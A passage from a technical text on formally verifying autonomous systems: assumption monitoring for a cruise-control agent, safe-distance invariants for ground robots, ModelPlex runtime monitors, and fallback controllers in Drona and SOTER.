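The original agent will not accelerate in unsafe conditions even if the driver wants to, and it brakes when "safe" disappears even if the driver is accelerating. Since many people think an autonomous vehicle should not override its driver, Ferrando and colleagues removed these restrictions and checked the modified agent against the same property.

The property is now false in the unstructured model, because the car never brakes if the driver keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions. The checker proves the property in the structured model because nobody accelerates in unsafe conditions there. The "when" constraint removes exactly the four subsets in which the modified agent fails.

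They then ran the modified agent in a simulator of a motorway with several lanes and other vehicles, and caused a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor logged an error at the moment of acceleration because it could not accept "driver accelerates" appearing in its current state. It also printed that state, state 1 above, which allowed only "safe" appearing or either fact disappearing. The proof no longer applied to the run from that event on.

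The right response depends on when the violation occurs. According to Ferrando and colleagues, if it occurs in testing, the developer should revise the assumption, generate a new model and check the agent again. After deployment, the system should hand control to a human or a failsafe, or reason afresh about whether it is still safe. For the modified agent, a new model cannot restore the proof, because the property holds only under the false assumption. Somebody has to decide whether the driver or the brake takes priority, and change either the agent or the requirement.

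The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and about 0.68 milliseconds for the rover. A car at motorway speed travels less than two centimetres in 0.5 milliseconds. Neither time increased as the run went on, over about 500 events, and the monitor added almost nothing to the system's memory use.

These figures measure how long the monitor takes to process an event, not how long it takes to detect that the world has departed from the model. In the rover experiment, Ferrando and colleagues forced the mast to fail when the agent told it to open. The monitor did not react at first, because a missing percept produces no event. It reported an error only at the rover's next command, a 45-degree turn of the wheels, which the expression did not allow until the mast had reported open. If the rover had kept waiting for the mast, the monitor would have reported no error. The constraint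 would need a time limit to catch that, and EAASL has none.

The monitor also receives the same percepts as the agent. If the abstraction engine reports "safe" on a dangerous road and the driver accelerates, every event fits the model, so the monitor detects no violation. (The section on robots that check their assumptions describes monitors that compare measurements with a model of physical motion.) A violation may also be harmless. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a driver who presses both pedals will not necessarily crash, and they leave open how a system should tell a dangerous violation from a trivial one.

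### Assumptions about altitude instead of "safe"

One weakness of the car's assumptions is that they are about percepts. A percept such as "safe" can't be measured at the roadside, because it depends on how the abstraction engine classifies its data. In *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet extend the agent's boundary to include the software that turns numbers into symbols, and state their assumptions about the numbers. People can test an assumption about altitude or distance in the field, as they can the facts about the zoo turnstile.

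They also keep the environment apart from the agent altogether. Instead of writing a program that plays the world, they write a list of logical formulas and ask the checker whether

assumptions ⇒ property

holds on every possible run. Their example is a drone that inspects three points around a pylon. They checked, among other things, that it lands only at its landing place, that it flies only after the operator has started the mission, and that it eventually visits all three points.

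Dinh and Holvoet found many of the necessary assumptions when the checker returned counterexamples that revealed what they had taken for granted. They had to assume, for example, that taking off increases the altitude, that the altitude falls to zero only when the drone executes its landing action, and that the drone changes its position only by carrying out a movement while in the air. To prove that the drone visits all three points, they also had to assume that the operator never aborts the mission and that from some time on nothing blocks the drone's way.

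The written list makes it easy to see what the proof leaves out. The second assumption rules out the drone falling from the sky, so the proof that "it lands only at its landing place" doesn't cover a drone whose motor fails. The third rules out gusts of wind. A skilled reader can find both gaps in a few minutes, whereas they would be harder to spot in the code of a Java class. Each counterexample reveals either a fault in the agent or a missing assumption, and it is tempting to add an assumption because that is often less work than repairing the agent. If the list contradicts itself, no run satisfies it, so every property can be proved.

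If altitude and distance are real numbers, the model has infinitely many states, and the checker can search for counterexamples only up to a certain length, so it may miss a longer one. If they are bounded whole numbers, the check is complete but the model is coarser. Dinh and Holvoet ran both versions, and each took a few seconds.

Webster and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their unmanned aircraft. Most of their properties needed only an implicit model, which represents the physical world through the messages that the aircraft's subsystems send, such as an alert about an aircraft approaching head-on. But they also wanted to check a rule of the air that requires an aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from others, and an implicit model does not represent distance. They therefore built an explicit model with headings, speeds and positions. In this model, an intruder flies straight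 at the aircraft, a sensor detects it at 20,000 feet, and the agent turns right and later resumes its course. They checked this encounter for sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre, and the separation never fell below 500 feet.

To test the explicit model, they compared it with a detailed flight simulator. At a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the minimum separation was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. Aircraft turned instantly in the model but at 0.83 degrees per second in the simulator. Adding that turn rate reduced the model's minimum separation to 929 feet, and the agent passed the check again. The corrected model still overestimated the separation by 109 feet, which is an error in the dangerous direction. This didn't matter for a 500-foot rule, but under a 900-foot rule the agent would have passed in the corrected model and failed in the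 simulator at this range.

Webster and colleagues explain why the explicit model does not necessarily give a more trustworthy proof than the implicit one. A sensor that reports only whether an intruder is approaching head-on has two possible outputs, and the implicit model covers both at every moment, whatever the intruder is doing. The explicit model covers one head-on encounter, with an intruder that never changes course, at 1,001 sensor ranges. A different explicit model, in which the intruder never approached head-on, would leave the agent's avoidance plans unchecked. The researchers recommend using several models at different levels of detail.

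All these groups chose their assumptions by hand, but assumptions can also be computed. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method for systems that perceive the world through a neural network. An algorithm analyses the rest of the system to find the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the property holds, meaning the one that excludes as little as possible. Proving that the network, its sensors and the surroundings satisfy this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs at run time. The same idea would distinguish the two cruise-control agents, because the original needs no assumption for its property, while the modified one needs an assumption about what drivers do in danger.

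## A ground robot: proofs over continuous space and time

The proofs about the cruise-control agent do not cover whether its software reports "safe" at the right distance. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out how far moving obstacles have to be from a wheeled robot and proved that this distance is enough. Their model treats space and time as continuous, because a grid or a fixed time step can hide a collision.

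### Collisions between two samples

A simple way to check a planned path is to compute the robot's position at regular intervals and test each position for contact with an obstacle. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor at 2 m/s and the program tests its position every 0.5 seconds, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres. A post between 1.4 and 1.6 metres touches none of these points, so the program reports a clear path, but the robot hits the post after 0.7 seconds. A step of 0.1 seconds would find this post but could miss a pole 5 centimetres thick. If the program treats the robot as a point, it can miss any obstacle thinner than the distance the robot travels in one time step.

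Shorter steps require more computation and only reduce the problem. In *Continuous Collision Detection for a Robotic Arm* (2019), a stepped check with a step of 0.001 seconds took longer than a continuous check and still missed collisions. *A Method for Multi-Robot Asynchronous Trajectory Execution in MoveIt2* (2023) also reports undetected collisions between robot arms. The method's time step is adjustable, so that users can trade performance against safety, but the paper acknowledges that collisions between steps would still go unnoticed.

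Grids have the same weakness. If two robots in neighbouring squares of the rescue robot's grid swap places, each has a square to itself before and after the move, so a model that records only the squares contains no collision, although the robots met head-on at the border. *Collision Detection for Agents in Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) describes a grid-based check that avoids this by listing every square a path crosses and looking for two agents in the same square at overlapping times. It may raise false alarms, but it cannot miss a collision.

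### What makes a model of motion sound

The usual proof that a model with finitely many positions is a sound abstraction uses a simulation relation, which pairs each real position with a cell of the model. If the real robot can move from position x to x′ in one step, the model must allow a move from the cell of x to the cell of x′. We can then match any real run, step by step, with a run in the model.

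An engineer who designs a controller on the model also needs the condition that the real robot can carry out every command the model permits in a cell. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) introduced a relation that includes both conditions and guarantees that a controller meeting its specification in the model also meets it on the real system. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) states the result as an inclusion between sets of behaviours, the same form as Beh(E*) ⊆ Beh(E) in the first section.

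Suppose the cells are half a metre long, each time step is half a second, and the robot's speed is between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s. From the centre of the first cell, at 0.25 metres, the robot reaches a point between 0.75 and 0.85 metres, always in the second cell. A model computed only from cell centres therefore allows only the move to the second cell. But a robot that starts at the far end of the first cell and drives at 1.2 m/s reaches 1.1 metres, in the third cell. A sound model has to account for every starting point in the cell and allow both moves.

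This covers only the end of each step. Das, Sawarkar and Jagtap (2025), in *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems*, write that most methods of this kind give guarantees only at the sampling instants. To cover the time in between, the modeller needs an enclosure, a region that contains every position the robot can occupy during the step. In the example, the enclosure runs from 0 to 1.1 metres, and a post anywhere in that range counts as a possible collision.

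Das and colleagues prove that the system never leaves a ball that moves with it. They then enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goals by the ball's radius, and plan a route for the ball's centre. In one example, a pendulum must stay within 0.2 radians of upright. The ball has a radius of 0.018, so its centre must stay within 0.182. A larger ball makes the plan more conservative and may leave no route through cluttered surroundings.

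*ColNav* (Sudha, Hatledal and Coates, 2026) also encloses the future positions of other moving objects. It treats time as a third coordinate, so the places an object might reach form a tube that widens towards the future. Two robots can collide only where their tubes intersect. In tests where the other objects did not move as predicted, the robot always reached its goal, while the best alternative did so 65 percent of the time. The guarantee is narrower than that result suggests. It holds only if each object keeps a constant velocity, known to within stated error bands, so a person who turns a corner may leave the tube.

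An enclosure also depends on how long the robot may take to make its next decision. Mitsch and colleagues assume an upper limit ε on this reaction time, which includes delays in the sensors, the computer and the motors. Without such a limit, no distance would be safe, because the control program might never run again.

### The robot, the obstacle and the loop

Mitsch and colleagues model the robot as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations. They write it as a hybrid program, in a small programming language that has differential equations among its statements:

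(obstacle chooses ; robot chooses ; both move)*

The star means that the program repeats the loop any number of times. One round goes like this:

1. The obstacle picks any direction and any speed up to V.
2. The robot picks one of three options. It may always brake with full power b. If it is standing still, it may stay where it is. If the obstacle is farther away than a certain safe distance, it may accelerate at its maximum rate A and choose a new curve.
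3. Both move, as the differential equations prescribe, for any length of time up to ε. The robot's speed cannot drop below zero, since brakes do not make it reverse.

The program doesn't specify which velocity the obstacle picks, so the proof has to work for every velocity the model allows. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, defends this kind of open choice by pointing to our limited knowledge of what other agents may do. The model limits only the obstacle's speed, so the obstacle could be a person, a dog or another robot, and it may change direction every round or even chase the robot.

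The model also leaves the robot's choices open. It is based on the dynamic window algorithm, which first finds the speeds and curves from which the robot can still stop in time, then picks the best one for reaching its goal. Mitsch and colleagues leave out the second step and prove that every speed and curve from the first is safe, so the result holds however the robot ranks them.

The theorem has the form φ → [program] ψ, which means that if φ holds at the start, ψ holds after every run of the program. Here φ requires mainly that the robot starts from a standstill, and ψ is passive safety:

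v ≠ 0 → distance > 0

The robot touches no obstacle while it is moving. Step 3 may end at any moment, so a run can stop halfway through a movement, and ψ has to hold there too. The proof therefore covers the post at 1.4 metres, which the program that tested positions every half second missed.

### The invariant

The loop can repeat forever, so nobody can check every run one at a time. The proof instead uses an invariant, a statement that holds at the start, stays true through every round and implies the desired property. For passive safety it is

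v ≠ 0 → distance > v²/2b + Vv/b

A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate b travels v²/2b before it stops, which takes time v/b. In that time, an obstacle with maximum speed V can come closer by Vv/b. The invariant therefore requires that a moving robot can still stop before the obstacle reaches it.

The invariant holds at the start because the robot is standing still, and it implies that the distance is positive while the robot moves. Each of the robot's three options must also preserve the invariant. Standing still trivially does.

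If the robot brakes for a time t, its speed falls to v − bt. The robot covers vt − bt²/2 and the obstacle at most Vt, so the distance between them shrinks by at most the sum of the two. The right-hand side of the invariant shrinks by exactly that sum, because its first term falls by vt − bt²/2 and its second by Vt. If the invariant held before braking, it still holds, so the robot may brake at any time without checking anything.

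### The safe distance, term by term

Accelerating can break the invariant, so the robot must first check its distance to the obstacle. In the worst case, the robot accelerates straight towards the obstacle while the obstacle moves straight towards it at speed V, and the robot makes its next decision only after the full reaction time ε.

- In that time the robot covers εv + Aε²/2 and the obstacle covers εV.
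- The robot's speed is now v + Aε, and the invariant has to hold at this speed. The remaining distance must therefore exceed (v + Aε)²/2b + V(v + Aε)/b.

Expanding the square gives v²/2b + (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2), and the other fraction gives Vv/b + (A/b)εV. Adding everything up and collecting the terms that contain ε, we get

distance > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first two terms are the distance the invariant requires at the current speed. In the last term, the second bracket is the distance the robot and the obstacle cover during the reaction time. Multiplying it by A/b gives the extra distance needed because the robot has gained speed and must lose it.

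A robot might drive at 2 m/s, brake at 2 m/s², accelerate at 1 m/s² and react within 0.1 seconds. If obstacles move at no more than 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, the terms add up to 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 × 0.355, or about 3.03 metres. At 3 m/s, a jog, they add up to 1 + 3 + 1.5 × 0.505, or about 4.76 metres. The difference is about 1.7 metres because the jogger moves 1.5 m/s faster than the walker during the up to 1.15 seconds the robot needs to react and stop.

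A robot programmed with V = 1.5 may therefore accelerate towards a jogger just over 3.03 metres away. If the jogger runs straight at it, the robot brakes at its next decision, but they collide after about 0.66 seconds, while the robot is still moving at about 1 m/s. The theorem remains true, because it assumes that obstacles move no faster than V, and the jogger exceeds that speed.

Platzer makes Smith's point about models with file names: renaming a proof about a bouncing ball "car.kyx" makes no car any safer. Even as a model of a ball the file is wrong, since it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. (A monitor could detect the jogger's speed at run time, and the next section describes ModelPlex, which derives such monitors from the verified model.)

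The derivation above follows a straight line, but the robot drives in curves. The proof avoids calculating the curves by showing that the robot stays within a square around its last position, whose half-width is the distance it has driven, and that the obstacle stays within a similar square of half-width Vt. The robot therefore measures distance as the larger of the separations along the two axes. An obstacle straight ahead along an axis must be 3.03 metres away, but one on the diagonal must be about 4.29 metres away. This makes the robot more cautious than necessary but keeps the arithmetic manageable. The model also treats the robot as a point and enlarges the obstacles by the robot's shape to compensate. The theorem prover KeYmaera carried out 85 percent of the proof steps automatically, and the researchers supplied the invariants.

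### Four meanings of "safe"

Passive safety allows collisions with a robot that has stopped, because no controller could guarantee more against an obstacle that is free to chase the robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore ask which collisions are the robot's fault, and they prove safety under four different answers.

| Notion | Assumed of obstacles | What the robot guarantees | When the obstacle is to blame |
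|---|---|---|---|
| Static | They never move | It never touches an obstacle | Never |
| Passive | Speed at most V | It touches nothing while it is moving | It ran into a stopped robot |
| Passive friendly | Speed at most V, braking power at least b₀, reaction time at most τ | Also, when it stops, it leaves the obstacle room to stop | It had room to stop and did not |
| Passive orientation | Speed at most V | While moving, it touches no obstacle that it could see when it chose its curve | It came from outside the robot's field of view |

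A passively safe robot may stop anywhere, including right in front of a cyclist who can no longer brake in time. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes a safety system for a nuclear-inspection robot, likewise notes that a robot that stops in a hazardous location is not necessarily safe. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop, which adds V²/2b₀ + τV to the required distance. For an obstacle that moves at V = 1.5 m/s, reacts within τ = 0.5 s and brakes at b₀ = 1.5 m/s², this adds 1.5 metres, so our robot would need 4.53 metres instead of 3.03. The proof shows that the obstacle can stop in time, not that it will. It also assumes a maximum reaction time and a minimum braking rate for the obstacle, and a bicycle with worn brakes may not meet the second assumption.

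Passive orientation safety is for robots that can't see all around. Under plain passive safety, a robot with an obstacle close behind it has to stop, even if it could steer away. The weaker notion lets it drive on, but it must be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its curve, since something may be standing just beyond. Obstacles that come from outside this area are simply not covered. To conclude that there will be no collisions with a moving robot, one has to add that unseen obstacles keep out of its way. This is reasonable where lanes separate the traffic, and much less so in an open hall, where two robots side by side that look only straight ahead may collide when their paths cross. (The section on self-driving cars turns to the following distance that this division of blame implies on a road.)

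### Imperfect sensors and brakes

So far the robot knows its position and speed exactly, and its brakes always work as specified. Mitsch and colleagues relax each of these assumptions separately, by letting a value vary within a fixed interval and proving passive safety for every value in it. For the robot above, with V = 1.5, the effects are as follows:

- **Position.** If the robot's estimate of its own position can be off by up to Δₚ, the safe distance grows by Δₚ. An error of 10 centimetres gives 3.13 metres.
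- **Speed.** If the measured speed can be off by Δᵥ, the robot must assume that it is driving faster than measured by that amount. An error of 0.1 m/s gives about 3.23 metres.
- **Brakes.** If the ground may reduce the braking power to a fraction Δₐ of its normal value, b becomes bΔₐ throughout the formula. The robot has to allow for good grip while it accelerates and poor grip when it brakes. With half the braking power, the distance is 5.71 metres.

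For this robot, a slippery floor matters far more than a mediocre position sensor. The intervals don't show how likely each value is, so the proof must hold for the most extreme value as well as the most common one. An engineer can choose an interval that contains, say, 95 percent of the errors, but then the guarantee is only probabilistic.

The models still idealise some things. In the version with an uncertain speed, the robot still knows exactly when it has stopped, which Mitsch and colleagues defend as realistic. The models also treat the obstacle's position as exact. Mitsch and colleagues leave errors in measuring the distance to it for future work, and expect them to be easier to handle than errors in the robot's own location. In the basic model, an obstacle can change its velocity only when the robot makes a decision, which is unrealistic for pedestrians. They also proved passive safety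 for a version without this restriction.

### Proving that the robot gets somewhere

A robot that never moves satisfies all these safety properties except perhaps the friendly one, which also depends on where the robot is standing. Liveness proofs are meant to rule out such useless robots, and they need different assumptions. Safety proofs assume an upper limit on the obstacle's speed, but an obstacle that respects this limit can still step into every new path the robot chooses, so the robot never reaches its goal.

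Mitsch and colleagues start with a robot on a straight lane without obstacles. Its engine and brakes work, it reacts within time ε, and it must stop inside a region around a waypoint. Near the region the robot may not exceed an approach speed V_g, and the region must be longer than V_gε + V_g²/2b, or the robot might overshoot. At 0.5 m/s, with our robot's brakes and reaction time, the minimum length is about 11 centimetres.

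The proofs show that at least one run reaches the region and that no run goes past it. This means the robot can get there if it makes the right choices, but not that it always will. With a stricter controller that may not dawdle, every run arrives by a deadline. The deadline must allow time to reach the approach speed, drive the distance at that speed, stop, and react. For our robot, starting from rest 5 metres from the region, this is 0.5 + 10 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 10.85 seconds.

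They prove that the robot can get past an intersection with an obstacle on the crossing road, provided that the obstacle never moves slower than a minimum speed V_min. Without this assumption, the obstacle could block the intersection forever, for example if it were a wall.

The assumption that the obstacle moves at V_min or faster was added to prove that the robot makes progress, but safety also depends on it. The robot may pass behind the obstacle if, even at V_min, the obstacle will have crossed by the time the robot arrives. Suppose V_min is 1 m/s, the obstacle is 0.4 metres short of the crossing point, and the robot is 1 metre short of it, driving at 2 m/s. The rule lets the robot drive on and even accelerate. If the obstacle is a pedestrian who walks onto the crossing point at 1 m/s and stops there, the robot needs a metre to brake and has far less.

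### What a wider bound costs

A larger V keeps the proof true in more worlds, but it makes the robot slower. For the robot in the example, the formula gives these values:

| Assumed speed limit V of obstacles | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Speed allowed with an obstacle 3.03 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing moves) | 1.31 m | 3.19 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s (brisk walk) | 3.03 m | 2.00 m/s |
| 3 m/s (jog) | 4.76 m | 1.30 m/s |
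| 6 m/s (fast run) | 8.21 m | 0.64 m/s |

Mitsch and colleagues give similar figures for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds. In a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, it may drive at up to 1.48 m/s if obstacles never move, but only 0.77 m/s if they can move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 metres on either side, the limit falls from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. Another robot, which reacts more slowly and must allow for faster obstacles, cannot pass through the door because it would need 0.42 metres of clearance even from a standstill.

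A model with a single maximum obstacle speed V assumes that even a door frame could move toward the robot at that speed. Mitsch and colleagues therefore verified a version in which each obstacle has its own speed limit, so walls can have a limit of 0 and pedestrians a higher one. This saves a lot of time, but the robot now has to classify obstacles correctly. If it mistakes a parked car for a wall and the car pulls out, the proof no longer applies.

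Other ways to reduce the required clearance need no new assumption about the obstacles. The robot can check the acceleration it is about to use instead of the maximum, which reduces the clearance from 3.03 metres to 2.85 if it is only holding its speed. A robot that drives in a tight circle can measure the obstacle's distance from the circle. In one example, the robot drives 4 metres in a second but never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it started, whereas the simpler condition requires at least 4 metres of clearance. Richer checks can take more computing time, though. The planner in *ZAPP! Zonotope Agreement of Prediction and Planning for Continuous-Time Collision Avoidance* (2024) checks for collisions in continuous time, which improved safety with practically no loss of speed, but a version without those checks had half as many constraints to solve and ran faster.

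The robot could also estimate the limits from what it observes. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) proves safety among obstacles with known limits on speed, acceleration and turning rate, and adds an estimator that sets these limits from recent observations. With high probability, the estimated limits are at least as large as the true ones. But this guarantee depends on a short record of motion, and watching a person walk may reveal little about how fast they can run.

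An operator can also make a low V true, for example by keeping bicycles out of a warehouse or fencing off the robot's lane. The robot can then drive faster under the same proof, but its safety depends on people enforcing those restrictions.

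## Robots that check their assumptions while running

The proof about the ground robot assumes that no obstacle moves faster than a limit V, which a jogger can exceed. But the robot measures the positions of obstacles many times a second, so its computer could compare each new measurement with the model and report any mismatch. Such a check can show that the proof covers the present run up to the latest measurement, though not that the model covers everything the real environment might do. The monitor for the cruise-control agent did this for percepts. A moving robot needs a check on physical motion, and the check is only useful if it reports a problem in time for the robot to respond.

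### Two measurements of a bouncing ball

Platzer uses a bouncing ball to explain ModelPlex, a method he developed with Stefan Mitsch for deriving such checks from a verified model. The ball has a height x and a velocity v, which is positive when it rises. It falls under gravity g until it reaches the ground, where its velocity changes from v to −cv. The factor c, between 0 and 1, is the share of its speed that the ball keeps after a bounce. For c = 1, Platzer proves that a ball dropped from height H never rises above H. The proof uses the invariant 2gx = 2gH − v², which relates the ball's speed to the height it has lost.

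The monitor compares two consecutive measurements, the old values x and v and the new values x⁺ and v⁺. It accepts them if

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)² and x ≥ 0 and (x⁺ > 0 and v⁺ ≤ v, or x⁺ = 0 and v⁺ ≥ −v)

The equation requires the ball to trade height for speed at the right rate. The part in brackets requires gravity to have reduced the upward velocity, with the sign reversed if the ball has just bounced.

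Suppose someone drops the ball from 1 metre, with g rounded to 10 m/s². After 0.2 seconds the ball is at 0.8 metres and moving at −2 m/s. Both sides of the equation are −4, so the monitor accepts the step. If the next measurement comes just after the bounce, a ball with c = 1 is moving upwards at 4.47 m/s, and both sides are −16. A real ball that keeps 80 percent of its speed is moving at only 3.58 m/s, so the right-hand side is −8.8 instead of −16 and the monitor reports a violation. Platzer notes that real balls violate the monitor for this reason.

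The real ball still never rises above H, and it stays lower than the model predicts. The alarm means that the proof no longer applies, though the property still holds. A better proof would use the invariant 2gx ≤ 2gH − v² to cover every c from 0 to 1, and its monitor would accept any bounce that loses speed. A looser model causes fewer false alarms, as long as the property can still be proved in it.

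### From a theorem to a formula

A safety theorem covers every run of the model, whereas the monitor checks only that one round of the model's loop can lead from the old values to the new ones. In a small example from Mitsch and Platzer (2018), *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, each round of a program either adds 1 to *a* or sets *b* to any number up to 3. The monitor accepts a step if *a* has risen by 1 and *b* is unchanged, or if *a* is unchanged and the new *b* is at most 3. From *a* = 2, *b* = 3, it accepts a step to *a* = 3, *b* = 3 and rejects one to *a* = 2, *b* = 4.

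The theorem prover KeYmaera X does this rewriting before the robot starts operating and proves each step correct. At run time, the robot only has to put its measurements into the finished formula.

Suppose the invariant held at the start and the monitor has accepted every step so far. Each observed step then matches a run of the loop, and the safety proof shows that every run of the loop preserves the invariant. So the invariant still holds, which implies that the robot is safe now. The robot will remain safe as long as its motion keeps fitting the model.

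ModelPlex derives three monitors from one model, which Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) summarise in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*:

- The model monitor compares what happened with the whole model, including the physics. For the ground robot, it would report a jogger who covers 0.3 metres in 0.1 seconds when the model allows 0.15.
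- The controller monitor compares the latest decision with the decisions that the verified controller could have made. It would reject a command to accelerate when an obstacle is too close.
- The prediction monitor estimates the worst that the latest decision could lead to if the physics deviates from the model by a bounded amount.

The controller monitor makes it possible to use a controller that nobody has verified, including one that a machine-learning system has produced. Platzer also describes training such a system with the monitor switched on, so that it learns early which actions the monitor will veto. The system may then come to rely on the monitor, and it learns nothing about situations outside the model. (The section on language-model agents describes a comparable check on calls to software tools.)

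### Noisy sensors and slow drift

Real sensor measurements would never satisfy the ball's equation exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer assume that each measurement lies within a known distance Δ of the true value. Their monitor accepts two measurements if, under the model, some true value near the first could have led to some true value near the second. Because this check is lenient, they also require a proof that the controller's commands are safe for every true value that its measurement allows. For imprecise motors, the monitor similarly accepts a step if some disturbance within known limits would explain it.

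A monitor that compares only neighbouring measurements misses slow changes. In one published example, an aircraft measures the speed of an intruder, which the model assumes to be constant, with an error of up to 0.1. If it reads 0.58, then 0.70, then 0.82, the monitor accepts both steps, because neighbouring readings may differ by up to 0.2. But the first reading means the true speed is at most 0.68, and the third means it is at least 0.72, so the speed cannot be constant. In general, the true value may vary by up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n accepted steps, where Δ is the maximum measurement error. After ten steps that is 2.2, more than four times the intruder's speed of 0.5 in the example.

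Mitsch and Platzer fix this by carrying forward an interval for the true value. The first reading gives 0.48 to 0.68, and the second narrows this to 0.60 to 0.68. The third would require a value between 0.72 and 0.92, which is outside that interval, so the monitor reports a violation.

They tested the monitors in simulations of an aircraft, a water tank and a train. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With random sensor errors, 94 percent of the steps that the water-tank monitor accepted fitted the model, and it accepted 93 percent of all the steps that fitted. They also derived a monitor for the ground robot but did not simulate it. The version for uncertain sensors has a formula with almost 11,000 operators, which took about half an hour to derive.

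The theorems assume that sensor errors never exceed Δ, which is harder to check than the other assumptions. If the ground robot's obstacle sensor froze, it would report an obstacle standing still. The robot's model allows obstacles to stand still, so the monitor would accept the readings while a person walked towards the robot.

### What a fallback can still rescue

Mitsch and Platzer reject the simpler approach of monitoring the safety property itself, for example that a car stays at least a foot away from other cars, because a collision may already be inevitable when the distance falls below a foot. Ordinary software can often stop and report an error, but in the physical world "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else".

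A bad command is the easy case because the controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors, so the robot can discard a bad one and use the fallback's command instead. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the invariant still holds afterwards if it held before, if the verified controller could have chosen the fallback's command, and if the motion that follows fits the model.

The model monitor reports a violation in the physical world only after it has happened. The theorem for this case shows that the invariant would have held if the fallback had taken over at the last measurement before the violation. In practice the fallback starts one measurement late, and whether that is soon enough depends on the remaining safety margin.

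In the previous section, the ground robot was programmed with V = 1.5 m/s, and a jogger ran at it at 3 m/s from just over 3.03 metres away. The monitor reports the jogger after 0.1 seconds. By then the gap is about 2.5 metres and the robot is moving at 2.1 m/s, but the robot needs about 4.25 metres to stop before the jogger reaches it. The fallback can only brake, which the robot would have done anyway, so they still collide.

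If the jogger starts 6 metres away, the gap is about 5.5 metres when the monitor reports the violation, and a robot that brakes at once stops in time. Without a monitor, the robot could keep driving until it could no longer stop in time. So the monitor helps mainly when an assumption fails early, before the robot's safety depends on it.

Aniculaesei and colleagues tested this in simulation with a service robot that meets an obstacle coming towards it in the same lane. They model-checked the robot assuming that obstacles move no faster than 0.2 m/s, and rewrote the model by hand in Python. If a monitor detects a faster obstacle within a "reaction radius" around the robot, the robot brakes.

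Aniculaesei and colleagues varied the obstacle's speed and the radius and counted the collisions. When the radius was too small, the robot collided even with obstacles that respected the 0.2 m/s limit. With a large radius, it still collided with obstacles that were too fast. With a radius in between, it avoided some obstacles that exceeded the limit, so the monitor kept it safe in more situations than the assumption covers. Their claim that a violated assumption means a violated safety property is therefore too strong. The results hold for one lane and one obstacle that never turns, so they don't show how large a radius a robot would need in a hospital corridor.

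### A drone that has to stay in its tube

A drone may also rely on assumptions about its own autopilot. In *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017) built a surveillance drone with a tool called Drona. They wrote the mission-planning and execution software in about 3,500 lines of P, a language for event-driven programs, and model-checked that software. The autopilot was a third-party product, and they had no equations for how the drone moves under its control.

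The model checker therefore relied on the assumption that, given the command "go to this point", the drone stays within a tube around the straight line to the point and arrives close to it within a certain time. If this is true, the planner only has to choose routes whose tubes touch no obstacle.

They used more than 1,000 recorded flights to estimate a formula for the tube's radius, based on the distance and direction of the flight. For a level flight of 10 metres, the formula gives a radius of about 1.7 metres. They then flew the drone 50 times around a tilted figure of eight, and it left its tubes on two of the flights. A wider tube would have contained those two flights, but the planner would have had to reject more routes between buildings.

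Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is tight but not sound, so they added a monitor. It calculates how far the drone is from breaking the assumption, and a shrinking margin serves as a warning before the drone leaves the tube. In simulated flights with the real autopilot software, the monitor detected two stretches where the drone strayed from its tube. On another flight, a monitor for the obstacle rule detected that the drone had come within half a metre of an obstacle. They do not specify what the drone should do after a warning. *Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, a related paper on Drona, proposes automatically starting a recovery procedure that brings the system into a safe state.

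The model checker also found that the software let the drone take off with a low battery. Simulation had missed this error because the simulator always started with a full battery. Similarly, the fuel error in the unmanned aircraft described in the section on cruise control did not appear in simulation because the simulated aircraft never ran short of fuel. Several more hours of simulation after the model checking found no new errors in the P code, only some in its interface with external C code.

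### Handing over to a safer controller

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, describe a programming framework in which a fallback is part of the design. Each protected task has two controllers. One is fast but untrusted, for example because a neural network computes its commands. The other is slower, and its developers have verified that it keeps the robot inside a set of safe states. A decision module checks the state at regular intervals of length Δ and applies two rules:

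- If the untrusted controller is in charge and some sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ, the safe controller takes over.
- If the safe controller is in charge and the robot has reached a smaller, "safer" set, the untrusted controller gets control back.

The safe controller must be able to keep the robot in the safe set forever, so the set excludes states in which the robot hasn't hit the wall yet but no longer has room to stop. The ground robot must therefore be at least v²/2b from the wall, which is 1 metre at 2 m/s. With Δ = 0.1 seconds, the decision module must allow for 0.2 seconds of full acceleration before braking, so it switches to the safe controller when the wall is less than 1.63 metres away. The formula in the previous section allows for only 0.1 seconds and gives 1.31 metres. The extra 0.1 seconds ensures that the safe controller runs at least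 once before the robot can leave the safe set.

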